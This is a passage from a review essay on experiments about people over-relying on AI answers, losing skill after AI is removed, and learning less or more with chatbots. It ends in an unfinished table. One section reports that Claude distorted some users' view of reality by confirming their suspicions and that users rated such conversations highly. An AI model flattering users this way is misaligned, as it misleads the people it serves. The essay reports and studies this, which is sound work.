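In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't simply stopped trusting it.

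The improvement could have come from the money, the feedback or both. Money gives people a reason to think harder. People can learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes, but also that the obvious answer to this sort of puzzle is usually wrong, which would help them even without AI. When they had no chatbot, people with pay and feedback got 64.2% of puzzles right, compared with 42.4% for the control group. Shaw and Nave would have needed a group with only pay and another with only feedback to separate the two causes.

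The higher rejection rate also makes pay and feedback look more protective than they were. Compared with working alone, using a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy from 42.4% to 30.7% in the control group (11.7 points) and from 64.2% to 45.5% in the group with pay and feedback (18.7 points). The difference between these losses could easily be chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from a wrong chatbot. People with pay and feedback did so well alone that the chatbot would have to be right about 53% of the time to be worth using.

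In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of paying people for correct answers without giving them feedback. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and offered advice from an AI model that was nearly always wrong. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to ask for advice, these participants asked for it on 4.9 and 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for the others. With money at stake, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% in one experiment and from 11% to 16% in the other.

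Money alone can make people rely on AI less, though they still asked the AI about most of the questions. The questions and payments were too different from Shaw and Nave's for these results to show how much of Shaw and Nave's effect came from feedback.

### Authority, saved effort or justified trust?

People might accept a wrong answer because the AI seems authoritative, checking is too much work, or they have good reason to think the answer is right. Klein and Klein's sovereignty trap combines the first two. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behavior. Someone in a hurry can rely on a tool she doesn't much trust.

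People can't work out the answer to a film question, such as the colour of a uniform, by thinking harder. If they don't remember it, the easiest response is to say so. In Marcoccia and colleagues' first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could ask it. Requesting an answer and typing it in took more effort than leaving the box blank, so a wish to avoid effort can't explain why they did it. They must have thought the AI's answer was worth giving, or at least better than none.

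They were badly wrong about that. With no money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have reached. Their confidence was also far higher, at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. The effect was similar in a final experiment where the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

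Their confidence was fairly reasonable. Most people know chatbots as tools that are usually right about ordinary facts, and nobody had warned the participants that the researchers had picked questions to make this one fail. Trust was also fairly reasonable in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where participants had no reason to suspect that hidden instructions were making ChatGPT give wrong answers. But unlike the first group, Shaw and Nave's participants could have caught the mistakes themselves with a quick check, so many of them over-relied on the chatbot even if their trust was reasonable.

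Experiments with source labels test authority more directly. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) gave people identical numerical advice, such as an estimate of the weight of a person in a photograph, and said that it came either from an algorithm or from other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This was not necessarily a mistake, since algorithms often estimate numbers better than people do. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

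### Confident wording, explanations and sources

Chatbots can also sound authoritative. Ibrahim and colleagues note that chatbots imitate experts by using citations, structured answers and an assertive tone, and that they state invented facts as fluently as true ones. Confidence is a useful signal among people, because a plumber who says she is certain about a leak usually has better grounds than one who says "perhaps". Someone who judges a chatbot by its confidence will misjudge its answers if its tone has little to do with its accuracy.

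Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) varied how sure AI answers to multiple-choice questions sounded. People had more confidence in answers that sounded surer, and in longer explanations even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine that expressed doubt either in the first person or impersonally. First-person phrases like "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the system less and answer more accurately. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

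In another experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with a response from a fictional chatbot named Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its responses came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

| Theta's response | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
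|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. As with the puzzles, many participants would have given the wrong answer without Theta. Comparing the rows is more informative. Explanations made people more likely to agree whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources worked as a good check should, making people more likely to agree when Theta was right and less likely when it was wrong.

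The best format depends on how often the AI is right. When Theta was right half the time, people given only sources did best, answering about 53% of questions correctly, compared with 48% for those given only explanations. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, those given only explanations would have done better, with 72% correct compared with 69%. Explanations make people more willing to agree with the AI, which helps when it is nearly always right.

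The explanations may have persuaded people because they sounded expert, or because people weighed the reasons and found them plausible. Some people clearly read them. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. When the explanation contradicted the answer like this, people still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those questions.

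People probably failed to check largely because it saved effort. The links took one click to open and usually led to accurate information, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. Everyone received the same $3.75 however well they did, so they had little reason to check. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and they still usually got the answer wrong.

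These experiments suggest that people ask AI for answers mainly because they expect it to be right, and miss its errors partly because checking is tedious. A confident tone makes people more likely to do both. But no experiment has varied how authoritative the AI seems and how much effort checking takes at the same time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

### Deference in real conversations

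People in these experiments had little personal interest in the answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where people had more to lose. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, from eight days in December 2025, by their "disempowerment potential". This is the potential to leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

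Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which the chatbot could seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in less than 1% of conversations about software but about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, users asked what to write to a partner or an ex, replied "perfect" to the chatbot's draft and came back for the next message. A few later regretted sending the messages and told the chatbot "it wasn't me".

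When users treated Claude as an authority, they most often cast it as an expert or mentor. But Claude distorted people's view of reality mainly by agreeing with them, for example by confirming a user's suspicion that her colleagues were spying on her. These users already had a belief and found a fluent source that supported it, rather than giving up their own judgment for a superior one. Something similar happened in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where the chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people had already thought of.

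Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others. Companies that train chatbots to earn good ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage deference.

The transcripts can't show how often people accept wrong answers. A user may say "perfect" and then rewrite the message before sending it, or may send it, regret it and never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deference isn't harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors.

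Deferring to an AI about a relationship could have longer-lasting effects than deferring to it about a puzzle. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use "belief offloading" for cases where a person believes something because of what an AI system said, acts on it and goes on believing it. In one of their examples, a man asks a chatbot to help him word a complaint to his partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner was inconsiderate. He starts an argument on that basis, and from then on he sees the partner as someone who doesn't respect him. If he had asked for reasons on both sides and made up his own mind, Guingrich and colleagues would call it delegation.

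This is a theory presented without data to test it. The definition is also inconsistent, first requiring all three conditions and later allowing that the first two may be enough. The experiments with puzzles and film questions show only that people give the AI's answer at the time. To find out whether people keep such beliefs, researchers would have to ask them again weeks later, preferably without reminding them where the idea came from.

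### When deferring is the better choice

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a better judge can be the best choice. They designed their chatbot to be wrong about half the time, and the one in the film experiments was nearly always wrong. Real systems are often much more accurate than either, and sometimes more accurate than professionals.

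In 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presented MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that imitates a panel of doctors, and tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed 85% of them correctly, while 21 doctors diagnosed 19.9%. But the doctors had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out, so the result probably exaggerates how much better the system is than doctors in ordinary practice.

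Suppose a doctor diagnoses half of her cases correctly on her own, and an AI system gets 80 out of 100 right. If she always follows the system, she will also get 80 right. Now suppose she overrules it 20 times, in ten cases where it was right and ten where it was wrong, and finds the correct diagnosis in five of the cases it got wrong. She loses ten correct diagnoses and gains five, so she ends up with 75. Overruling the system helps only if she can tell its good answers from its bad ones, which may be hard for someone who does so much worse alone.

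An observer could not tell justified deference like this from cognitive surrender. If the doctor accepts nearly everything the system suggests, she might also accept nearly all of its mistakes and still be making the best decision available to her. A high rate of accepted errors therefore shows over-reliance only if people could have caught the errors without rejecting too many good answers.

Critics reply that people become worse at catching errors as the errors get rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A good AI system's mistakes may also be harder to recognise, because its developers will already have fixed the obvious ones.

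This is true, but it doesn't usually make a more accurate system worse. If AI makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers and people catch half of them, 5 get through. If it makes 1 mistake in 100 and people catch only a tenth, 0.9 get through on average. The better system would be worse overall only if each remaining mistake did more than about five times as much damage, or if people became so careless that they also stopped contributing anything themselves. Something like this may have happened to Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who did worse with the better system.

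The remaining mistakes could well do more damage when many people depend on the same system. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that several institutions may buy the same AI and therefore share its weaknesses. A patient whose doctor misses a rare disease can get a second opinion from a doctor with different blind spots, but if both doctors defer to an AI that misses the disease, the second opinion will probably be wrong too.

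## Do people perform worse and give up sooner once the AI is removed?

In three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues gave some participants AI and took it away partway through. Those participants then solved fewer of the next few problems than people who had worked alone, and in two of the experiments they also gave up significantly more often. The experiments with planted errors can't show whether people who accept a chatbot's answers think well without it, because participants who had AI kept it until the end.

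### Fractions, reading and a skip button

In the first two experiments, participants did calculations with fractions. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had access to each problem, so they could get the answer by typing a few words. After 12 practice problems (11 in the second experiment), the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone did three more problems alone. The instructions had mentioned that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. In the third experiment, participants answered reading questions from SAT practice material, five with the AI available and three without it.

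People could skip any problem, and a skipped problem counted as wrong. The instructions stressed that pay did not depend on correct answers, so skipping did not reduce anyone's pay.

| Experiment | People recruited | Solved: AI group | Solved: controls | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
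| 3. Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer test problems in all three experiments. The evidence that they gave up more is weaker. In the second experiment, the largest of the three, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (P = 0.239). In the third, the difference was statistically significant but based on few skipped questions, about 20 among 85 AI users and two or three among 83 controls. These counts include answers people gave in under five seconds, too fast to have read the texts.

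### Why the first gap is too large

The 17-point gap in the first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because Liu and colleagues screened people on problems that the AI group could solve with GPT-5. The screening removed 26% of the controls but only 3% of the AI group.

As a rough calculation, suppose the dropped participants would have solved 20% of the test problems. Including them would lower the controls' solve rate from 74% to about 60% and the AI group's from 57% to about 56%, shrinking the gap from 17 points to 4. If they would have solved 40%, the gap would be about 9 points.

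The second experiment fixed the problem with a pretest. Everyone tried three fraction problems without help before learning which group they were in, and Liu and colleagues used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap was now 6 points. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, about 140 in each group, the AI group still solved less of the test than the controls (78% versus 85%, P = 0.03), while the two groups skipped problems at similar rates (7% and 5%).

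The controls in the second experiment lost their panel of worked examples before the test, but losing three examples you have already read is probably less disruptive than losing a system that solves the whole problem for you.

The second experiment also introduced a new difference between the groups. Its instructions urged only the controls to use pen and paper and to take their time. Controls who reached the test with a pen and a page of working had an advantage unrelated to AI's effect on people's minds. The reading experiment likewise told only the controls to take their time.

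### Skipped problems and wrong answers

The solve rate is the share of problems people attempted multiplied by their accuracy on those problems. In the first experiment, the AI group attempted 80% of the test problems and solved 57% of the full set, so its accuracy on attempted problems was about 71% (57 ÷ 80). The control group attempted 89% and solved 74%, for an accuracy of about 83%.

If the AI group had skipped as rarely as the controls and kept its 71% accuracy, it would have solved about 63% of the problems, which is 6 points more than it did. So skipping explains roughly 6 of the 17 points, and wrong answers explain the other 11. The same calculation works for the other two experiments:

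| Experiment | Accuracy on attempts: AI group | Accuracy on attempts: controls | Gap in solve rate | Points from skipping | Points from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 71% | 83% | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| 2. Fractions | 79% | 83% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3. Reading | 83% | 90% | 13 | 6 | 7 |

Skipping accounts for about two-fifths of the gap each time. This may be an overestimate, because people are more likely to skip problems they would have got wrong anyway.

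More of the gap, then, came from people who tried a problem and got it wrong. This could reflect a lack of effort as well as a loss of ability, because any answer counted as an attempt, however careless. Someone who adds 2/3 and 1/4 and types 3/7 may not know how to add fractions, or she may know how but not bother to find a common denominator when a wrong answer has no penalty. On the reading test, a person who picks an option at random after six seconds has also made an attempt, and has a one-in-four chance of being right.

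The gap could also come from practice that the AI group missed. The first test problem in both fraction experiments, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of a practice problem, and the second test problem contained the same sum in brackets. A control participant who had done all the practice had twice worked out that 2/3 + 1/4 is 11/12 in the past few minutes, while someone who had asked GPT-5 may never have worked it out.

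Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading results, since five questions can hardly improve an adult's reading, though they might teach someone how the test works. Every question presented two short texts and asked how one text's author would respond to the other, and the correct answers often resembled each other. Of the three experiments, the reading one is therefore the best evidence that people were making less effort, but it is also the smallest.

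### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification. The answer-seekers did worst on the test, while the hint-seekers did not do significantly worse than the controls. Between the pretest and the test, the skip rate rose by 11 percentage points among answer-seekers, 6 among controls and 4 among hint-seekers.

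Participants chose whether to ask for hints or answers, so this doesn't show that hints are safe and answers harmful. Everyone earned the same amount, so someone who just wanted to finish had good reason to ask for answers while the AI was available and to skip problems once it was removed. She might have skipped just as many in the control group.

Liu and colleagues point out that the answer-seekers and hint-seekers had similar solve and skip rates on the pretest. But the pretest came at the start and contained three short problems, such as 1/2 ÷ 1/4, which even an impatient person may be willing to try. The test came 11 problems later. Random assignment shows that being in the AI group lowered the average score by 6 points. If the entire loss fell on the answer-seekers, they lost an average of about 10 points, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

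To find out, researchers have to decide how people use the AI. *Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated experiment on essay writing, divided 900 adults into three groups. One group had to use the AI's text with minimal changes. Another had to submit a position and an outline before opening the AI panel, then compare their points with the AI's and rewrite the essay in their own words. The third had no AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote another essay without AI. The topics were whether to ban private cars from city centres and whether to move to a four-day week, and half the participants started with each topic.

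Two raters scored the reasoning from 1 to 7 without knowing which group each writer was in. The people who had copied from the AI scored 0.38 points (0.28 standard deviations) lower than those who had never had it. The people who had to write an outline first did not score below the no-AI group. The way people use AI therefore matters, but the two AI groups differed in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible.

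The essay experiment supports the finding that people do worse without the AI, but provides little evidence that they give up sooner. The copiers spent slightly longer on their second essay than the no-AI group (11.8 minutes against 11.5), though a limit of 10 to 12 minutes left little room for a difference. About 13% of the copiers never finished this part of the study, compared with 9% of the no-AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

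As with the fractions, the no-AI group had just practised the skill that the test measured. Chenghai Liu and colleagues also removed 69 people from that group who seemed to have used AI secretly, but could not screen the AI groups in the same way. The result held when they included all 900 people and estimated the missing scores statistically.

### Studies that found no harm

No outside team seems to have repeated the fraction or reading experiments. Several other teams have studied whether people do worse on other tasks after losing AI, and some found that people don't.

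In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 111 people play one Othello endgame with an AI coach and then two more without it, while 100 others played all three alone. Othello is a board game in which players capture each other's discs. In the first game, people with the coach finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those playing alone. In the later games, the coached group was ahead by a quarter of a disc, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 discs behind to 1.09 ahead.

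The Othello study's null result is informative because the interval is narrow. The standard deviation of players' scores was about 3 discs, so the interval rules out a loss much larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That excludes a loss as large as the one in the reading experiment, where AI users were 0.42 standard deviations behind, but the 0.19 loss in the second fractions experiment is at the edge of what the study could exclude.

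The Othello players may have been unusually engaged, because Siyan and colleagues accepted only people who could write a good prompt and required them to send the coach at least five messages. Players who more often explained their own thinking to the coach did better in the later games (a correlation of 0.36), and those who more often asked it for the solution did worse (−0.22). These players also chose how to use the AI, so the correlations have the same weakness as the split between answers and hints.

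In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had been offered cheap hints were slower afterwards but no less accurate. They took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for people who had faced expensive hints and 92 for those who had never had any. Perhaps they had practised less, but they kept going for longer rather than giving up sooner. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites another null result, a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people at the time but led to no detectable learning or loss of skill.

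The largest experiment with money at stake also found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. They then had to explain the cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions, all without AI. They could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about $18), more than 15 times the hourly minimum wage, depending on how well they did on both parts.

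Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on the follow-up than those who hadn't. Among people with more education, the difference was 0.07 and could have been due to chance. This happened even though 64% of assistant users pasted a full AI-written reply into their answer.

But the follow-up asked about the same business problem, so people could do well by remembering what the AI had told them. The equivalent in the fractions experiment would have been asking people for the answer to a problem that GPT-5 had just solved. Cruces and colleagues accept this, and describe the gains as "carry over" instead of learning. Among people who had asked the AI for a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task did much better on the follow-up than those who rushed (0.73 versus 0.07 standard deviations above people who rushed and asked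 for little help). Those who rushed may not have read the AI's diagnosis, but people who take their time may also do better at everything.

The students in Contractor and Reyes's study also had money at stake, and they did better on the test if they had been allowed to study with AI. The benefit was about a quarter of what students learned in a study session without AI, and some of it remained a week later. These students were learning something new, so the AI could explain things they didn't know. Most adults have already studied fractions, and the AI mainly saved them the work.

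These better results can't be credited to the money, because the experiments with pay also used different tasks, tests and AI systems from the ones without it. Nobody seems to have repeated the fractions experiment with pay for correct answers, or with a test the next day. Grace Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the impairment lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with regular use. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation* reported their work in October 2026, but the experiments don't rule out that people recover within ten minutes too.

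### Why might people give up sooner?

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. After watching GPT-5 solve a dozen fraction problems in seconds each, a person may find two minutes with a pen unreasonably slow, though it would have seemed normal an hour earlier. She is then more likely to use AI again, which makes working alone feel even slower.

Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same AI answers but making some people wait a minute for each one. If the explanation is right, people who got instant answers should afterwards expect problems to take less time, and should skip them sooner. The effect should also fade over a longer test, as people get used to their own pace again. Three test problems are too few to show whether it does.

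Their other explanation is that people who don't work alone never find out what they are capable of. A student who doesn't know which problems she can solve may give up on one she could have finished. To test this, researchers could ask people to predict whether they will solve each problem, then remove the skip button and make them try. If poor self-knowledge is the cause, the AI group should wrongly predict failure more often than the controls.

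The little evidence available points the other way. In the Othello study, people who had used the coach rated their success in the later games higher than the others did (2.95 against 2.51 on a questionnaire), although they had played no better. The AI seems to have made them overconfident, and overconfident people have more reason to keep trying, at least until a problem proves harder than they expected. The essay experiment found no sign that people's monitoring of their own thinking explained the lower scores, but its design could not rule this out.

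Perhaps neither explanation is needed. Someone who has missed practice on a dozen problems will find the next one harder, and if she earns the same either way, skipping it is sensible. Grace Liu emphasised the loss of "productive struggle" when she described the concern to Live Science, which is closer to this account than to a change in motivation.

A second control group could separate the effect of missing practice from the effect of using AI. This group would do something unrelated during the practice period, such as a crossword, and then take the same fractions test. If they solved as few problems and skipped as many as the AI group, missed practice would be enough to explain the results. If they kept trying while the AI group gave up, using the AI itself must have made people less persistent.

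## Do people learn less when AI supplies the answers?

People usually learn less of a skill if AI does the practice for them, but they can learn more about an unfamiliar subject if AI explains it to them. The fractions experiments provide little evidence about either case because most adults have already studied fractions. The relevant studies gave AI to people who were still learning.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

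Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic from earlier in the course, the pupils practised problems on it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

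The researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help during the practice period. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also given it correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

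| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. These widely quoted figures are percentages of the textbook group's scores, which were low. The loss on the exam was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10 points).

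Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher during practice than pupils with a textbook, but apparently learned no more. They did no detectably worse on the exam, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 3 points or a gain of more than about 2.

Exam marks counted towards pupils' final grades, so a lack of effort is a less likely explanation here than in the fractions experiments, where people were paid the same regardless of their performance. But practice marks counted too, which gave pupils a good reason to copy, and the message they most often sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?"

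When Bastani and colleagues gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils might therefore have done badly because it taught them mistakes. If so, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the practice problems it usually got wrong. The study found no significant evidence of this for logical errors, which were most of GPT Base's mistakes, and only weak evidence for arithmetic errors. The researchers concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" instead of thinking through the problems.

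Withholding answers probably did protect GPT Tutor's users from learning less, but the comparison with GPT Base doesn't prove it. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, which could have protected them instead. Newer models rarely get school maths wrong, so they would mislead fewer pupils, but copying from them would also earn better marks. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss lasted until the next lesson.

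### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

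The AI group scored about 50%, compared with 65% for the group without AI, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). Anthropic's summary of the study gives the second figure as 67%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is a gap of 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in all talking to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. Programmers without AI had to fix more errors during the tasks, so they had practised what these questions tested. This is a plausible example of AI reducing learning without making anyone less capable, because the assistant prevented mistakes that people would have learned from.

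The instructions probably made the loss larger. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could, paid them $150 regardless of their quiz score, and prompted the AI group to use the assistant. Under those conditions, a programmer has little reason to study Trio once the code works. The experiment is therefore a better guide to learning on the job under a deadline than to learning from a course. It also tested people only once, immediately after the task.

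How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Twelve of the AI users fell into the three lowest-scoring patterns, such as having the assistant write all the code, and their weighted average was about 33%. Another twelve, most of whom asked only about concepts, averaged about 69%, slightly above the 65% average of the programmers without AI. This doesn't show that AI did the second group no harm, because the better half of the no-AI group would also have scored above 65%. The pattern with the highest average, 86%, included only two people.

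### Understanding code that AI helped to write

Programmers also need to understand the particular program they are working on. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, published in November 2026, Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig tested this understanding in 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read a description of a third task without attempting it. The experimenter then planted errors in the code for all three tasks and asked the participants to find them without help.

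| Code | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Everyone worked under all three conditions, so differences between people can't explain the result. After adjusting for experience and other factors, the researchers estimated that people needed 41.6 seconds per error in code they had written with AI and 32.5 seconds in code they had written alone (p = 0.043). Memory seems to explain much of the difference. People said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in code they had written alone because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in code written with AI.

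Still, the AI users saved time overall. They finished writing in 14 and a half minutes on average, compared with almost 25 minutes without AI, and later spent an extra 30 seconds looking for errors, though they also missed slightly more of them. The tradeoff could be worse for a large program that someone has to repair months later, and some participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the task.

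Other results are mixed. The paper describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent, which does more of the work, remembered substantially less about their code. The paper also describes an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, with only 21 people, that found no major difference in understanding between people with and without AI. These results don't show that the participants became worse programmers, because someone can forget how one program works and still be able to write another.

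### Metacognitive laziness

Learners who depend on AI may also hand over the job of monitoring their own thinking (metacognition), such as checking whether a paragraph answers the question. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) gave this possible harm its popular name. The researchers had 117 students write and revise an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist, or with no extra help. They recorded what the students did on the computer and found that ChatGPT users did relatively little to evaluate their work or work out what the task required.

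The experiment did not find that AI harms learning, though people often cite it as evidence of harm. According to Fan's review, ChatGPT users wrote better essays and showed no detectable difference in how much they learned or how well they could apply it. With about 29 students per group, the experiment could probably have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was harmless either. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) warns that handing over planning and monitoring could also reduce students' intrinsic motivation, but the ChatGPT experiment detected no difference in motivation.

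Students sometimes have good reason to evaluate their own work less. When a human tutor points out a weak paragraph, the student doesn't need to find it herself, and people don't usually worry that this harms her metacognition. Evaluating her work less becomes harmful if she never learns to spot weak paragraphs, but a study of a single essay is too short to show whether that happens.

### A surprise test after 45 days

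Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing people. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. He let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT and told the others not to use any AI. About 45 days later, he invited them all to a session without saying what it was for, and gave them a 20-question test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

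The ChatGPT group reported preparing for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. Barcaui estimates that the score gap would have been 6.5 points instead of 11 if both groups had studied for the same time. This suggests that roughly two-fifths of the loss came from studying less, and the rest from how students used the time. But the hours are self-reported, and students who spend five hours with ChatGPT may be unusually motivated or confused. The paper also contains a mistake, because its averages and spreads for study time imply a test statistic of about 10.8, but it reports 4.92.

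Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. The experiment can't show this, because nobody took a test at the end of the two weeks. In his graph of forgetting, he assumes that both groups knew everything on the first day, but the ChatGPT users could easily have known less from the start.

Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though almost equal numbers came from each group. Barcaui also didn't check whether the control group secretly used AI. If they did, the effect would have looked smaller than it was.

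### Experiments in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the US, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Students who were free to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test afterwards than those who were not.

A week later, they still scored 3.9 percentage points above the control group's 50% (0.21 standard deviations), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). They also wrote a second essay on the topic without AI, and graders who didn't know each student's group rated these essays 0.24 standard deviations higher than the control group's (p = 0.083). Neither result is conclusive alone, but it is reassuring that both differences are in the same direction.

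The later results are also more trustworthy than the immediate one, though less precise. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking the rules on the first test cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations, whereas the later results don't have this problem.

How the students used ChatGPT may explain why they learned more. The most common use was asking it to explain a concept, which 56% of the AI group did, while 29% had it draft text. The AI group studied for as long as the control group, but on average spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information.

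Nine percent of AI users, probably six or seven students, did use ChatGPT only to do the work for them. Their first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, an enormous difference. The essays they wrote a week later without AI were 0.14 standard deviations worse than the control group's. With so few students, the second figure could easily be wrong in either direction, but the first essays clearly didn't show what these students could do alone.

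In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), university teachers designed their own ways of using AI in their classes. Their students improved by 0.32 standard deviations compared with control classes (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams that mostly took place on paper and under supervision. Fan describes an experiment in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI system judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities the researchers measured. These people did the task themselves and received criticism from AI, which is nearly the reverse of asking a chatbot for an answer.

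### Why do the results conflict?

The four experiments that compared unaided test scores with and without an ordinary chatbot differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Task | Study time | Test | Effect of AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
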